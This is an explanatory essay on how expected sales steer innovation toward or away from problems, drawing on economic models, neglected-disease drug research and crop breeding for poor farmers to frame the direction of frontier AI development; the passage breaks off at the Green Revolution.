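# How market demand steers frontier AI toward some problems and away from others

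## How expected sales decide what gets invented

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One such model can draft a contract, write software or advise a farmer on when to sow. Turning it into a reliable product for any of these jobs takes separate work: gathering data, testing the answers, adapting the tool to local languages or hospital records, and keeping it running. Companies mostly do that work where they expect someone to pay for the result.

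An application's private value is what its developer can earn from it. Its social value is the total benefit to everyone it affects, whether or not they pay. The two often rise and fall together, in which case developers seeking profit also work where they do the most good. When they don't, an application can be worth a great deal to society and attract almost no developers. Economists study this as part of the direction of innovation (what people invent, as opposed to how much), and most of their evidence comes from medicine, farming and energy.

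### What a developer compares

Most of the cost of a new drug, seed or software product comes before the first sale, and it is the same whether a thousand people use the product or a hundred million. A developer goes ahead if expected revenue covers this fixed cost:

N × m × s > F

N is the number of people who would use the product. The margin m is the most a typical user would pay over the product's life, minus the cost of serving that user. The share s is the part of this margin that reaches the developer, since some people use the product free, others copy it, and competitors push the price down. Economists call the ability to capture an invention's value appropriability, which is low when s is low. F is the development cost. A more careful version of the formula would account for risk by multiplying the left side by the chance of success. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy,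 Esche and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison, in which a firm or laboratory takes part only if its expected rewards outweigh the time, money and effort required.

As a result, what a person can buy depends on how many other people want the same thing. The economist Joel Waldfogel makes this argument in his 2007 book *The Tyranny of the Market*. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, he found that black and white Americans preferred different radio formats. A larger share of black residents listened to the radio in cities with larger black populations, and the number of white residents made no difference. But black residents were less likely to subscribe to a newspaper where the white population was larger, because a typical city had only one major daily and it catered to white readers' tastes in those places.

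Innovation tends to rise in fields where expected sales rise, which economists call the market-size effect. During the American Civil War, the Union navy cut Britain off from Southern cotton, and British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. Patents for spinning machinery surged, while weaving patents and patents outside textiles did not. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) cites this episode, which the economic historian Walker Hanlon documented, as an example of the effect. Economists have also measured it in drug development.

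The share s is usually small. William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy after the Second World War kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary of his work. Consumer AI shows a similar gap. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American adults whether they would give up AI chatbots for a month for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on such tools in 2025. The ratio is uncertain because the choice was hypothetical, the revenue figure leaves out business customers, and half of the users would have taken about $11, but only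 a very large error would close the gap.

If s were low for every application, there would be too little invention overall, but it would not necessarily tilt toward particular applications. It tilts because m and s differ between applications.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer can build either an AI tool for a million office workers or one for a hundred million poor farmers, at the same cost.

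| | Office tool | Farm tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users (N) | 1 million | 100 million |
| Benefit per user, after the cost of serving them | $300 | $20 |
| Margin a user can pay (m) | $300 | $2 |
| Share the developer collects (s) | 50% | 10% |
| Expected revenue | $150 million | $20 million |
| Development cost (F) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Social value | $300 million | $2 billion |

The office tool would earn $100 million more than it costs, so the developer builds it. The farm tool would do more than six times as much good but lose $30 million, because farmers have little cash and most of them can get the advice from a neighbour who has already paid. Fixing either problem would make the farm tool profitable. If farmers could pay the full $20, revenue would reach $200 million even at a 10% share. If the developer could collect half of the $2, revenue would reach $100 million.

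An application like this is underserved, meaning that one more dollar of development would do more good there than where companies now spend it. A small budget alone doesn't establish that, because the problem may be minor or cheap to solve, or the next dollar may achieve nothing because nobody knows how to proceed. Similarly, in the case of radio stations, *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* accepts that small groups get fewer products but denies that this alone proves bias against them. One has to estimate what another station would cost and what its listeners would gain.

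### Four reasons for neglect

Economists reserve the term "market failure" for cases where some people could benefit without anyone else losing, but don't. Problems can also be neglected for other reasons, which call for different remedies.

Poverty among buyers lowers m, but it is not in itself a market failure. A market can work perfectly by the strict test and still produce almost nothing for people without money. In the example, the farm tool is worth $200 million counting only what farmers can pay. That exceeds its cost, so the developer's inability to collect is a true market failure. Counting the other $1.8 billion means valuing a farmer's gain at more than the farmer can spend, which is a judgement about the distribution of income. Part of that gap may still be a market failure if farmers would gladly pay from the harvest but nobody will lend to them until then. The direct remedy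 for poverty is to give poor people money and let them choose what to buy, and *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) shows when that is not enough. In its model, steering innovation is more valuable when the social safety net is less efficient, but once technology has devalued labour past a certain point, the best policy shifts back toward redistribution.

A developer cannot charge for some benefits, a market failure that lowers s. The extreme case is a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Most knowledge is close to a public good, because once a researcher publishes a method, rivals can use it.

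Externalities are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A vaccinated person protects neighbours who paid nothing, and a coal plant harms people who never bought its electricity. N × m × s leaves out both effects, so firms do too little that helps outsiders and too much that harms them. This market failure overlaps with the difficulty of charging users, but the remedy can differ, since a patent helps an inventor collect from users but doesn't reduce a coal plant's smoke.

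Technical difficulty raises F or lowers the chance of success, but it may not be a market failure, because a government or charity would face the same obstacle. American policymakers overlooked this when they promoted biofuels. Clancy and colleagues recount that a 2007 law required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of ethanol. Producers of corn ethanol, a mature technology, met their schedule through 2022. Producers of cellulosic ethanol, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants, also had guaranteed demand but lacked the necessary science, and they fell so far short that the Environmental Protection Agency repeatedly cut the required volumes.

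Checkability is how easily and reliably people can tell whether an AI system's output is right. Poor checkability is a technical problem when nobody can tell. It is a market failure when the seller can tell but the buyer can't, because buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't see, and good products lose out to bad ones.

A tool that works and has a willing buyer can still fail if nobody pays for the staff needed to use it. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) gave the example of software that identifies how each pupil learns best. It would need more teachers, with more flexible skills, and schools were not paying for either, so more money for developers would not have helped much.

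### Acemoglu's model of distorted innovation

Acemoglu built a quantitative model from two of these ideas, unpriced harms and differences in how much an inventor can collect.

The economy makes its goods with two technologies that can partly replace each other, such as clean and dirty energy or prevention and cure. A fixed number of scientists choose which one to improve. Whoever invents a new machine owns it and earns a markup, its price minus its production cost, on every unit sold. Scientists therefore choose the technology with the highest markups and sales, and they ignore externalities because nobody charges or pays them for those.

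As a technology advances, its products get cheaper, which reduces the reward for improving it further. But past advances in a field also make the next one easier, which Acemoglu calls path dependence. Scientists work on both technologies if path dependence is weak enough, but they all end up working on one if it is strong.

He compares this outcome with the choice of a planner who can reassign scientists but cannot change prices or taxes. Call D the planner's ratio of technology 2 to technology 1, divided by the ratio the market produces:

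D = [ (μ₁/μ₂) × (1+μ₂)/(1+μ₁) × (1−τ₂)/(1−τ₁) ]^(σ/(1−δσ))

If D is below 1, technology 2 gets too much research. Each μ is a markup, and μ/(1+μ) is the fraction of the price that is profit. Each τ is the harm a technology does to outsiders as a fraction of what it adds to output. The exponent depends on σ, how easily one technology replaces the other, and δ, the strength of path dependence. The exponent is greater than 1 in all of his estimates, so small differences in profit or harm lead to larger differences in research.

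Acemoglu estimated σ and δ from patents and medical articles, and took the markups and harms from other data. The ranges in the table come from estimates over five-year and ten-year periods.

| Technology with too much research | Main assumption | D | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, against tools that make workers more productive | Losing a job costs a worker 15% of earnings, which firms ignore | 0.79–0.82 | about 1% |
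| The same | The loss averages 7.5% | 0.89–0.91 | 0.2% |
| Cures, against prevention | Markups of 170% on cures and 46% on prevention | 0.43–0.45 | 5–6% of health consumption |
| The same | Equal markups, but prevention gives about 60% more healthy years per dollar | 0.58–0.59 | 17–18% of health consumption |
| Fossil fuels, against clean energy | $26 of damage per ton of CO₂, counting the United States only | 0.44–0.57 | 2–3% |
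| The same | $185 per ton, counting the whole world | near 0 | very large |

In the health calculation, a 170% markup means that 63% of the price is profit, compared with 32% for a 46% markup, so the inventor of a cure earns about twice as much profit per dollar of sales. An exponent of about 1.2 then lowers D from 0.50 to 0.43. In energy, the exponent is close to 6 in the five-year estimate, so a harm of only 13% lowers D to 0.44.

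The direction of these results is more believable than their size. Acemoglu had no data that sorted medical research into prevention and cure, so he estimated σ and δ for health from articles on 279 diseases, though choosing among diseases is different from choosing between prevention and cure. His markups come from the accounts of listed companies, which often sell both kinds of product. For automation, D falls as low as 0.34 in some alternative specifications. He urges "ample caution". The model also has a single representative household, so its estimates cover market failure but not the neglect that comes from unequal incomes.

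There is no comparable estimate for AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in 2019 that tax rules favouring machines over workers, researchers' preferences and the head start of one approach were pushing AI too far toward automation. They conceded that they had no definitive evidence, and finding out what steers AI companies today would require newer data.

### Whether governments would choose better

Even if companies choose badly, it does not follow that anyone else would choose well. When Waldfogel's book appeared, the economist Glen Whitman replied that Waldfogel faulted the market for falling short of a perfection no institution offers, and asked which arrangement would do better (reprinted in Truth on the Market's *Glen Whitman on Waldfogel's Tyranny of the Market*, 2007). The science writer Matt Ridley argues that innovation happens in small cumulative steps and that governments hamper it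 when they try to direct it. Many government attempts to pick winners have failed over the years, and a 2022 study by Lee Branstetter and colleagues found that recent Chinese industrial subsidies had not made the firms that received them more productive.

Acemoglu accepts much of this. He thinks companies and scientists are best placed to experiment, and he doubts that officials can tell which untried technology will succeed. As a middle course, he proposes that governments correct only distortions they can measure without special technical insight, mainly externalities and differences in markups. For example, a government can know that carbon emissions do damage without knowing which battery technology will succeed. For the same reason, he leaves research fads out of his estimates, although he suspects they matter in AI. He also concedes that interest groups could capture a policy of redirecting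 research, as they have captured industrial policy before.

This seems right, but it helps less when people disagree about the measurement. People who agree that carbon does damage can still disagree about the price per ton. Many uses of AI have no agreed figure to start from, so a funder has to judge their social value case by case.

### Paying for effort, paying for results, and spillovers

A funder who has made that judgement can either lower the developer's cost or raise its expected revenue. Push funding lowers the cost by paying for research effort in advance, through a grant or free computing time. Pull funding raises expected revenue by paying only for a result, through a prize or a purchase commitment. Suppose the farm tool has an even chance of working, so its expected sales are $10 million against a cost of $50 million. A grant of just over $40 million would persuade the developer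 to try, while a payment on success would have to exceed $80 million. The expected cost to the funder is the same, but with pull funding the funder pays nothing if the tool fails, and the developer has to cover the $50 million up front.

Pull funding also lets the developer choose the method, which partly answers the objection about picking winners. It works only if the funder can define success in advance and verify it. Clancy and colleagues cite AI safety as a case where this condition isn't met, because a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks but be unable to specify what a verifiably safe one would look like. They recommend research contracts and actively managed programmes for such problems. Prizes can also set the wrong target. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, observed that prizes had typically rewarded demonstrations rather than products fit for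 wide use, and proposed making payment also depend on a market test.

Sometimes an application needs no special funding because it benefits from work funded for another application, an effect called a spillover. A model trained for office work may already handle farming well enough to do most of what the farm tool needs. If that cut the remaining development cost from $50 million to $15 million, the $20 million in expected revenue would cover it (assuming the tool is sure to work), and the developer would build the tool without a subsidy. Such spillovers lower F but have little effect on m or s, so an application that needs expensive local data or field trials can stay neglected however good general models become.

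## Medicines for the diseases of poor countries

Medicine offers the best measurements of the market-size effect, because regulators record every new drug and epidemiologists estimate how much harm each disease does. But diseases with larger drug sales could get more new drugs even if companies ignored the market, because good new drugs also create sales.

### What the baby boom did to drug research

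Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this problem by using changes in the age of the American population. People of different ages take different drugs. The young use the most antibiotics, for example, and people between 20 and 50 use the most contraceptives. The large baby-boom generation was in its twenties in the 1970s and between 30 and 50 in the 1980s and 1990s. As it aged, the markets for some drugs grew faster than others, for reasons unrelated to drug research.

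Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and calculated a potential market M for each category in each five-year period from 1970 to 2000:

M = sum over age groups of (u × i)

Here i is the total income of an age group in that period, and u is the share of income that people of that age spend on drugs in the category. They took u from household surveys of 1996 to 1998 and held it fixed, so M changes only when the income of an age group changes, mostly because the group grows or shrinks. If a new heart drug leads people to spend more on heart drugs, M stays the same. They then asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved more drugs in the categories where M grew faster. The method controls for permanent differences between categories, such as some diseases being easier to treat, and for changes that affect all categories at once.

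They found that a 1% larger market leads to roughly 5% more new non-generic drugs, and most of their alternative calculations gave between 4% and 6%. Approvals followed the size of the market five years later more closely than its current size, as expected if companies plan for an ageing population. The result also held when they controlled for the years of life lost to each group of diseases, federal research funding and earlier trends in approvals. That makes it less likely that growing markets just happened to coincide with scientific opportunities. But the estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error, the effect could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 9%.

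As a check, they calculated what an extra drug could earn. An average category gained ten non-generic drugs every five years, and they estimated that a market 2% larger would bring one more. In 1999 that 2% was worth $78 million a year, or roughly $1.1 billion over the 15 years for which a typical drug sells, compared with about $800 million to develop it. This comparison makes the estimate look more plausible than it should. If the market stayed 2% larger, one extra drug would arrive every five years, so three would end up sharing the additional sales. Each would get less than $400 million from them over its 15 years and would have to cover the rest of its development cost by taking sales from older drugs.

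### A much smaller estimate

In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) estimated that a 1% larger market leads to only 0.23% more new drugs. They used sales of branded drugs in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and filled in the missing years of each drug's life from the typical pattern for its class. To exclude sales that innovation itself had created, they used only the part of revenue they could predict from population, deaths from disease and national income. The 0.23% figure is an average across drug classes, and the estimate fell to 0.10% when they assumed the same response in every class.

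| | Acemoglu and Linn | Dubois and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Market | United States | 14 countries |
| Drugs counted | All non-generic approvals | New chemical entities only |
| Measure of market size | Spending predicted from age and income | Lifetime revenue of the new drugs in a class |
| More new drugs when the market grows by 1% | About 5% | 0.23% |

At 0.23%, bringing one more drug to market takes about $2.5 billion of additional revenue, equivalent to $203 million a year for 20 years. Dubois and colleagues compared this with accounting estimates. Developing a drug cost $800 million to $1 billion, and about half of revenue went to making and marketing it, so a drug needed to earn $1.6 to $2 billion to pay for itself.

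The choice of drugs and countries explains little of the gap between the two studies. Acemoglu and Linn counted new versions of old drugs, but when they counted only new molecules, the response was still 4.35%. When they added the populations of western Europe and Japan to the market, it fell only to 3.4%. The difference in how the studies measured market size probably matters more, since spending on a whole category can grow by 1% without revenue from its newest drugs growing by 1%. Dubois and colleagues said they could not tell how much each difference contributed.

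They did give a reason to doubt the larger number. A response of 4% or 5% would seem to mean that new drugs get cheaper to invent as companies invent more of them. More likely, new drugs get harder to invent, because competitors push prices down and researchers use up the easy ideas. Even the simple model Acemoglu and Linn used to introduce their work implies a response of about 1%. Most other studies find around 0.5%, although two studies of American policy changes, one on vaccines and one on early clinical trials, found nearly 3%.

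Acemoglu and Linn's figure also includes shifts of research between categories, since a growing category can draw money and scientists away from others. These shifts can be large even if total research hardly changes. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped adjusting for changes common to all categories, the response fell to 0.40%, though they warned that swings in the FDA's approvals caused part of that drop. These shifts are a good reason not to use 5% to predict how many more drugs the world would get if drug spending rose everywhere. The adjustment doesn't explain the gap between their estimate and that of Dubois and colleagues, who made the same one.

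All of these estimates come from drugs that already sell well, and they don't carry over to diseases whose patients have almost no money. Expanding a tiny market by 1%, or even doubling it, may bring no new drugs. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, companies do no research on a disease if its market is below a certain size.

A new drug for sleeping sickness would likely earn far less than $203 million a year. Tsetse flies spread this parasitic disease in rural Africa, and it almost always kills people who don't get treatment. Countries report fewer than 1,000 cases a year (Kaiser, 2026, *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*), so a drug would have to earn more than $200,000 per patient to bring in $203 million. Insurers in rich countries pay that much for some rare diseases, so the small number of patients would matter less if the patients were rich.

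### New drugs compared with the burden of disease

Patrice Trouiller and colleagues counted the new chemical entities that companies brought to market between 1975 and 1999. Of 1,393, only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Belen Pedrique and colleagues did the same count for 2000 to 2011, using a somewhat different list of neglected diseases, and found 4 out of 336. The share was about 1% both times, while these diseases caused roughly a tenth of the world's ill health and early death. When Pedrique's team included vaccines and new uses or formulations of older drugs, the share rose to 4%, or 37 products out of 850. Some of these products may have helped patients more than a new molecule would have, for instance by replacing an injection with a tablet.

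In *Does Global Drug Innovation Correspond to Burden of Disease?* (2018), Barrenho, Miraldo and Smith ranked diseases by burden and measured, across 493 uses for drugs, whether research was concentrated on diseases with a high or low burden. Among cancers, diseases of the heart and circulation, and disorders of muscles and bones, research went disproportionately to the diseases with the highest burden, which also had large markets. Among neglected tropical diseases, it went disproportionately to those with a low burden. The pattern was much the same in 1990 and 2010.

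The same mismatch appeared among mental disorders and disorders of newborn babies. Both are common in rich countries, where insurers and governments pay for drugs, so patients' poverty can't fully explain it. Researchers don't understand the biology of many mental disorders well, and companies have good reasons to be cautious about testing drugs on newborns.

Whether a disease is underserved depends on what the next dollar spent on it would achieve, so a mismatch with burden isn't enough to show it. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) gave early estimates of more than $100 in benefits for each dollar spent on neglected disease research. The same organisation, now called Impact Global Health, later raised the figure to more than $400, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025). Both organisations want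 governments to spend more, and these are average returns, which may be well above the return on the next dollar. Even if the estimates were ten times too high, though, the research would still be a very good use of money.

### Who pays when patients can't

Funders spent $4.17 billion on neglected-disease research in 2023, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), an edition of the annual G-FINDER survey. That was nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak, largely because inflation had eroded funding in 2022. Tuberculosis research received $806 million, against the target of $5 billion a year that governments agreed on at the United Nations in 2023.

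Governments have tried pull funding for these diseases, through commitments to buy vaccines and vouchers that speed up the review of another drug. But most of the money is push funding, some of which goes through product development partnerships.

A product development partnership is a non-profit organisation that runs drug development without expecting to recover the cost from sales. It raises money from governments and charities, chooses which compounds to pursue, and brings in companies and universities to do much of the work. The companies contribute compounds, manufacturing and experience with regulators. Because donors have already covered the development cost, the drug's price has to cover little more than making and distributing it. Anderson (2026) reports in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* that donors set up about a dozen such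 partnerships around the turn of the century. One of them is the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi).

DNDi and the French drug company Sanofi developed acoziborole, which cures the main form of sleeping sickness with a single dose of tablets. It came from work on boron-based molecules at Anacor, a small California company. DNDi and its partners chose it for development in 2009 and first gave it to healthy volunteers in 2012. In 2016 DNDi began a trial with 208 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Guinea, and the drug succeeded in about 95% of those with advanced disease. The European Medicines Agency gave a positive opinion in 2026, and the DRC registered the drug in June of that year.

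Getting from the choice of a compound to registration took 17 years. Almost all of that time was spent on safety studies, trials in remote areas and regulatory work, so finding compounds faster, for example by using AI to design drugs, would have saved little of it. The Gates Foundation, Médecins Sans Frontières and several European governments paid for much of the work. No investor who needed to earn the money back would have waited that long for such a small market.

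A rarer form of sleeping sickness also occurs in East Africa and accounts for under 5% of cases. Kaiser tested acoziborole on several strains of the parasite that causes it, including one resistant to several other drugs, and expects the drug to work about as well in those patients. Any benefit to them would be a spillover from research on the common form. So far the evidence comes from laboratory dishes, and someone would still have to pay for a trial.

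### The fall in funding

The partnerships depend on a few donors instead of a market, and those donors are now withdrawing. An earlier G-FINDER report, described in Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*, found that two donors had provided two-thirds of all neglected-disease research funding over ten years. In 2023 governments supplied 63% of the total, their lowest share on record, and the Gates Foundation gave 83% of the philanthropic money, according to Impact Global Health.

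The partnerships' funding for this research fell for five years in a row to a record low in 2023. Anderson reports that the Gates Foundation, by far their largest backer, then cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024, and that DNDi reduced its research spending by 23% in 2025. Britain, their largest government funder, raised its contribution by 55% in 2024 but is now cutting its whole aid budget. At a conference in Berlin in autumn 2026, Veronika von Messling, a senior official at Germany's research ministry, called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but told them that funders could no longer promise to keep every good one going.

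Total health aid fell by 12% in 2025 and by a further 5% in 2026, according to preliminary estimates in Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026). Britain made the largest cut in 2026, of 37%. These estimates mostly cover money for health programmes. Figures for research take longer to appear, so the size of the fall in research funding in 2026 is still uncertain. Funding for all global health research dropped from $14.3 billion in 2021 to just over $8 billion in 2024, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*, but this comparison can mislead because much of the earlier money was for COVID-19.

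The cuts followed changes in donors' budgets and priorities, and the German official's praise suggests that the research had not become less useful. A company with a promising cancer drug can replace a lost investor by offering another one a share of future sales. DNDi can't do this, because its drugs have almost no sales to share. Donors can make up for a small market only while they keep paying, and funding for a drug that takes 17 years to develop has to continue through several changes of government in each donor country.

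Between 2007 and 2023, 44 rich countries provided $71 billion for global health research, and about 90% of it went to institutions in those same countries, according to Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions*. This gives universities in donor countries a reason to defend the funding, but it also leaves poor countries with fewer laboratories of their own to continue the work if the funding ends.

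### Small markets, hard biology or poor delivery

The neglect of a disease can't be divided into a percentage caused by small markets and a percentage caused by other factors, because a drug helps a patient only if scientists can find it, someone pays to develop it and a clinic can deliver it. Removing one obstacle may achieve nothing while another remains. Asking which obstacle mattered most for particular diseases is more informative.

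The market was the obstacle to treating sleeping sickness. In the late 1990s doctors were still using melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. A safer drug, eflornithine, already existed, but its manufacturer had stopped making it in 1995 because it earned no profit. Hard biology can't explain that decision. Production resumed a few years later, after Médecins Sans Frontières had campaigned for it and other companies had found a market for eflornithine in a cream against facial hair. Acoziborole supports the same conclusion, since its development succeeded once donors funded it. It is only one success, though, and donors have also funded many compounds that failed.

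The main obstacle to an HIV vaccine seems to be scientific rather than commercial. HIV drugs earn large sums in rich countries, and public and charitable funders have spent heavily on vaccine research for decades. Yet large trials have repeatedly failed, mainly because the virus mutates quickly and evades the immune system. A bigger market would attract more attempts, but it would be unlikely to have produced a vaccine by now. Scientific difficulty is probably also the main obstacle to better treatments for many mental disorders.

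Poor access to care, weak commercial incentives and difficult science all slow progress against tuberculosis. Drugs that have existed for decades can cure most cases at low cost, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year. Many of them never get a diagnosis or can't complete the months of treatment. Better use of existing drugs would save many lives without new research. Companies also have little reason to develop shorter treatments or better vaccines because most patients are poor, and an effective vaccine for adults is scientifically difficult to develop.

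The small-market explanation is strongest where a workable compound exists and nobody will pay to finish or supply it. The drug counts by Trouiller's and Pedrique's teams can't show how many neglected diseases are in that position, because they don't distinguish drugs that companies never tried to develop from drugs that they tried and failed to develop. Acemoglu and Linn found no relation between the size of the American market and patents, which companies file years before a drug's approval. They suggested that companies may respond more to profit when they decide which drugs to finish than when they begin research, though they also had trouble matching patents to drug categories.

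Research can also make delivery easier. Eflornithine required intravenous infusions over many days, and doctors had to take fluid from a patient's spine to see how far the disease had advanced. A rural clinic can give acoziborole as a single dose of tablets. Someone still has to find the patients, which becomes harder and more expensive per case as the disease gets rarer. Radio Okapi's *150 prestataires de santé formés au déploiement d'un nouveau traitement* (2026) reports that 150 health workers in two Congolese provinces completed training in screening, diagnosis and treatment in November 2026, before the drug's introduction there. Such work depends on general health budgets. In low-income countries, total health spending per person fell by an average of 3% a year between 2024 and 2026, Think Global Health reports, even though governments increased their own spending by 8% a year.

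## Crop research for poor farmers

Seeds transfer between regions less well than blood pressure pills do, because a crop has to survive the local insects, diseases and weather. American maize growers can now buy seed that kills the corn rootworm by shutting down one of its genes. Large biotechnology companies have not targeted the maize stalk borer, a major pest in sub-Saharan Africa, according to CGIAR IAES, the evaluation service of an international network of crop research centres.

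In 1998, South African farmers began planting maize that Monsanto had engineered to kill the European corn borer. At first it also killed most stalk borers, but within about eight years some had become resistant. Farmers in poor countries often get technology like this, which works for them but less well than for the farmers it was designed for. This is less common in medicine, where a drug developed for rich patients usually either works for poor patients too or doesn't treat their illness at all.

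### Measuring the mismatch

Economists have suspected since the 1960s that researchers in rich countries develop technology that suits those countries and works less well elsewhere, an idea called the inappropriate technology hypothesis. Jacob Moscona explains in Harvard's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress* that the hypothesis was hard to test because economists had no good measure of which technology suits which place. *Inappropriate Technology*, a 2025 working paper by Moscona and Sastry, uses crop pests to build one.

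They started with a database that records where several thousand pests and pathogens live and which crops they attack. For each crop and each pair of countries, they calculated:

mismatch = 1 − c / √(a × b)

Here a and b are the numbers of pests that attack the crop in each country, and c is the number that live in both. Suppose 100 pests attack maize in one country and 64 in another, with 40 in common. The square root of 100 × 64 is 80, so the mismatch is 1 − 40/80, or 0.5. The mismatch would be 0 if the two countries had the same pests and 1 if they shared none.

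Two countries can share most of their wheat pests but few of their maize pests. Moscona and Sastry could therefore compare crops within the same pair of countries, which rules out explanations such as distance, trade barriers or a general difference in wealth.

A search of patents for the names of pests found that inventors mostly patented defences against pests in their own country. Rich countries do most of the research, so their pests get most of the attention. Roughly half of all private investment in agricultural research is in the United States, according to Moscona's Harvard article.

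They then used registers of new plant varieties, which show when a breeder seeks legal protection for the same variety in a second country. Fewer varieties crossed a border when the mismatch for that crop was larger, and the effect was stronger for varieties from the leading research countries. Countries also produced less of a crop when its local pests differed more from those in the leading research countries, even after allowing for how well the local land and climate suited the crop.

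Moscona and Sastry put these estimates into a model of world farming to calculate how much the agricultural productivity gap between countries would shrink without the mismatch. They concluded that inappropriate technology explains 15–20% of the gap.

That leaves at least 80% for other causes. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) list mismatch alongside weak education, poor management, distorted institutions and lack of credit as reasons why firms in poor countries are slow to adopt new technology. The data also have gaps, because few of the poorest countries appear in the variety registers and scientists in rich countries probably record pests more completely. But Moscona and Sastry found a similar pattern when they measured differences in climate and soil instead of pests, so poor record-keeping is unlikely to explain the whole result. Their 15–20%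 measures what farmers lose compared with having technology that fits, so it doesn't mean that imported seed leaves them worse off than having no new seed.

### Seed that farmers can replant

Seed bred for Iowa does worse in Kenya because of pests. Companies don't breed more seed for Kenya because farmers there have less money to spend, and for many crops companies also struggle to charge them for the seed they use.

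Wheat, rice and soybeans mostly self-pollinate, so a harvested grain grows into a plant much like its parent. A farmer can buy an improved variety once, replant it for years and give some to neighbours. Cassava, a starchy root that hundreds of millions of people eat, is even easier to copy because farmers grow it from pieces of stem. In the formula for a developer's revenue, the share s is therefore small even when the benefit to farmers is large.

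Hybrid seed solved this problem for maize. A breeder inbreeds two lines of maize until each is uniform, then crosses them. The offspring yield far more than either parent, largely because they carry two different versions of many genes. If a farmer replants the harvest, the genes get reshuffled and about half of these pairs become matching, which removes about half of the extra vigour. Farmers therefore buy new seed every year, and competitors can't copy the hybrid without the parent lines. American farmers began planting hybrids widely in the 1930s, and by 1960 nearly all US maize was hybrid.

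Even within the United States, seed companies went to the best markets first. Zvi Griliches showed in *Hybrid Corn* (1957) that Alabama's farmers adopted hybrids about a decade after Iowa's. The Alabama market was less profitable, and hybrids bred for the Midwest did poorly in the South. Griliches described hybrid corn as a method of inventing better corn for a particular locality, which breeders had to apply separately in each one.

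Patents and contracts can also stop farmers from replanting saved seed. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that an Indiana farmer could not grow new crops of Monsanto's patented soybeans from saved seed without permission. Enforcing such rights against millions of smallholders would cost more than it earned, and many countries choose to let farmers save seed. Stronger rights would attract more breeders, but poor farmers would have to pay each year for seed they now get free.

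Hybrids of a poor people's crop can also support a seed business. In 1965, public breeders in India released a hybrid of pearl millet, a grain grown in hot, dry areas. One of its parents came from the US state of Georgia, where breeders had not needed to select for resistance to downy mildew, a disease that attacks millet in India. In the early 1970s, the disease devastated hybrids with this parent. Indian breeders replaced them with resistant ones, private companies joined in, and hybrids now cover most of India's pearl millet area.

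### Who pays for research on which crops

Keith Fuglie's *The Growing Role of the Private Sector in Agricultural Research and Development World-Wide* (2016) estimates that private companies, excluding food manufacturers, spent $15.6 billion on agricultural research worldwide in 2014, up from $5.1 billion in 1990. Governments and non-profit organisations spent about $47 billion in 2016, according to the research programme Agricultural Science and Technology Indicators. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second adjusts for lower costs in poorer countries, but public money is clearly still a large part of the total.

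Rich countries have been withdrawing some of their public funding for agricultural research. American public spending was about $5.2 billion in 2019, a third below its 2002 peak after inflation, according to the US Department of Agriculture. The Pulitzer Center reports that public support was already weakening worldwide before the latest American cuts, as high-income countries grew complacent about their food supply.

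Companies rarely publish their research budgets by crop, so comparisons are rough. Corteva, an American company that earns most of its seed revenue from maize and soybeans, spent about $1.4 billion on research in 2024, including research on pesticides. NextGen Cassava at Cornell University, one of the largest cassava breeding projects, received $35 million over five years from 2018, or $7 million a year. If only a quarter of Corteva's budget went to maize, the company would be spending 50 times as much per year on maize as NextGen Cassava spent on cassava. Farmers worldwide plant roughly seven times as much land with maize as with cassava. Cassava research has other funders and many other companies work on maize, so the real ratio could be higher or lower, but closing the gap would take a lot of cassava research not counted here.

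Wheat gets less private research money than expected for such an enormous market, because farmers can save and replant the seed and public breeders have done much of the breeding. Sorghum and millet have the added disadvantage that their buyers are poor, though American farmers grow sorghum as animal feed, which pays for some research. People often call cassava, millet, sorghum, yams, cowpeas and similar foods orphan crops.

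Weak demand is only one reason progress on these crops has been slow. Cassava is hard to breed because many varieties flower irregularly and produce few seeds, and a new variety takes years to multiply from stem cuttings. Getting improved varieties to farmers is also a problem. Around 2010, they covered only about 35% of the area planted with 20 food crops in sub-Saharan Africa, according to a study of adoption led by Thomas Walker. The gap is partly due to a lack of suitable varieties, and partly due to bad roads, expensive fertiliser and a shortage of seed for varieties that already exist.

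### The Green Revolution

Public and charitable funders responded to the lack of private research with large-scale push funding. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government started a programme that grew into CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat centre. Norman Borlaug and colleagues there bred short wheat plants that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. The International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960, did the same for rice. Farmers across Asia and Latin America adopted the new varieties along with fertiliser and irrigation, a change known as the Green Revolution.

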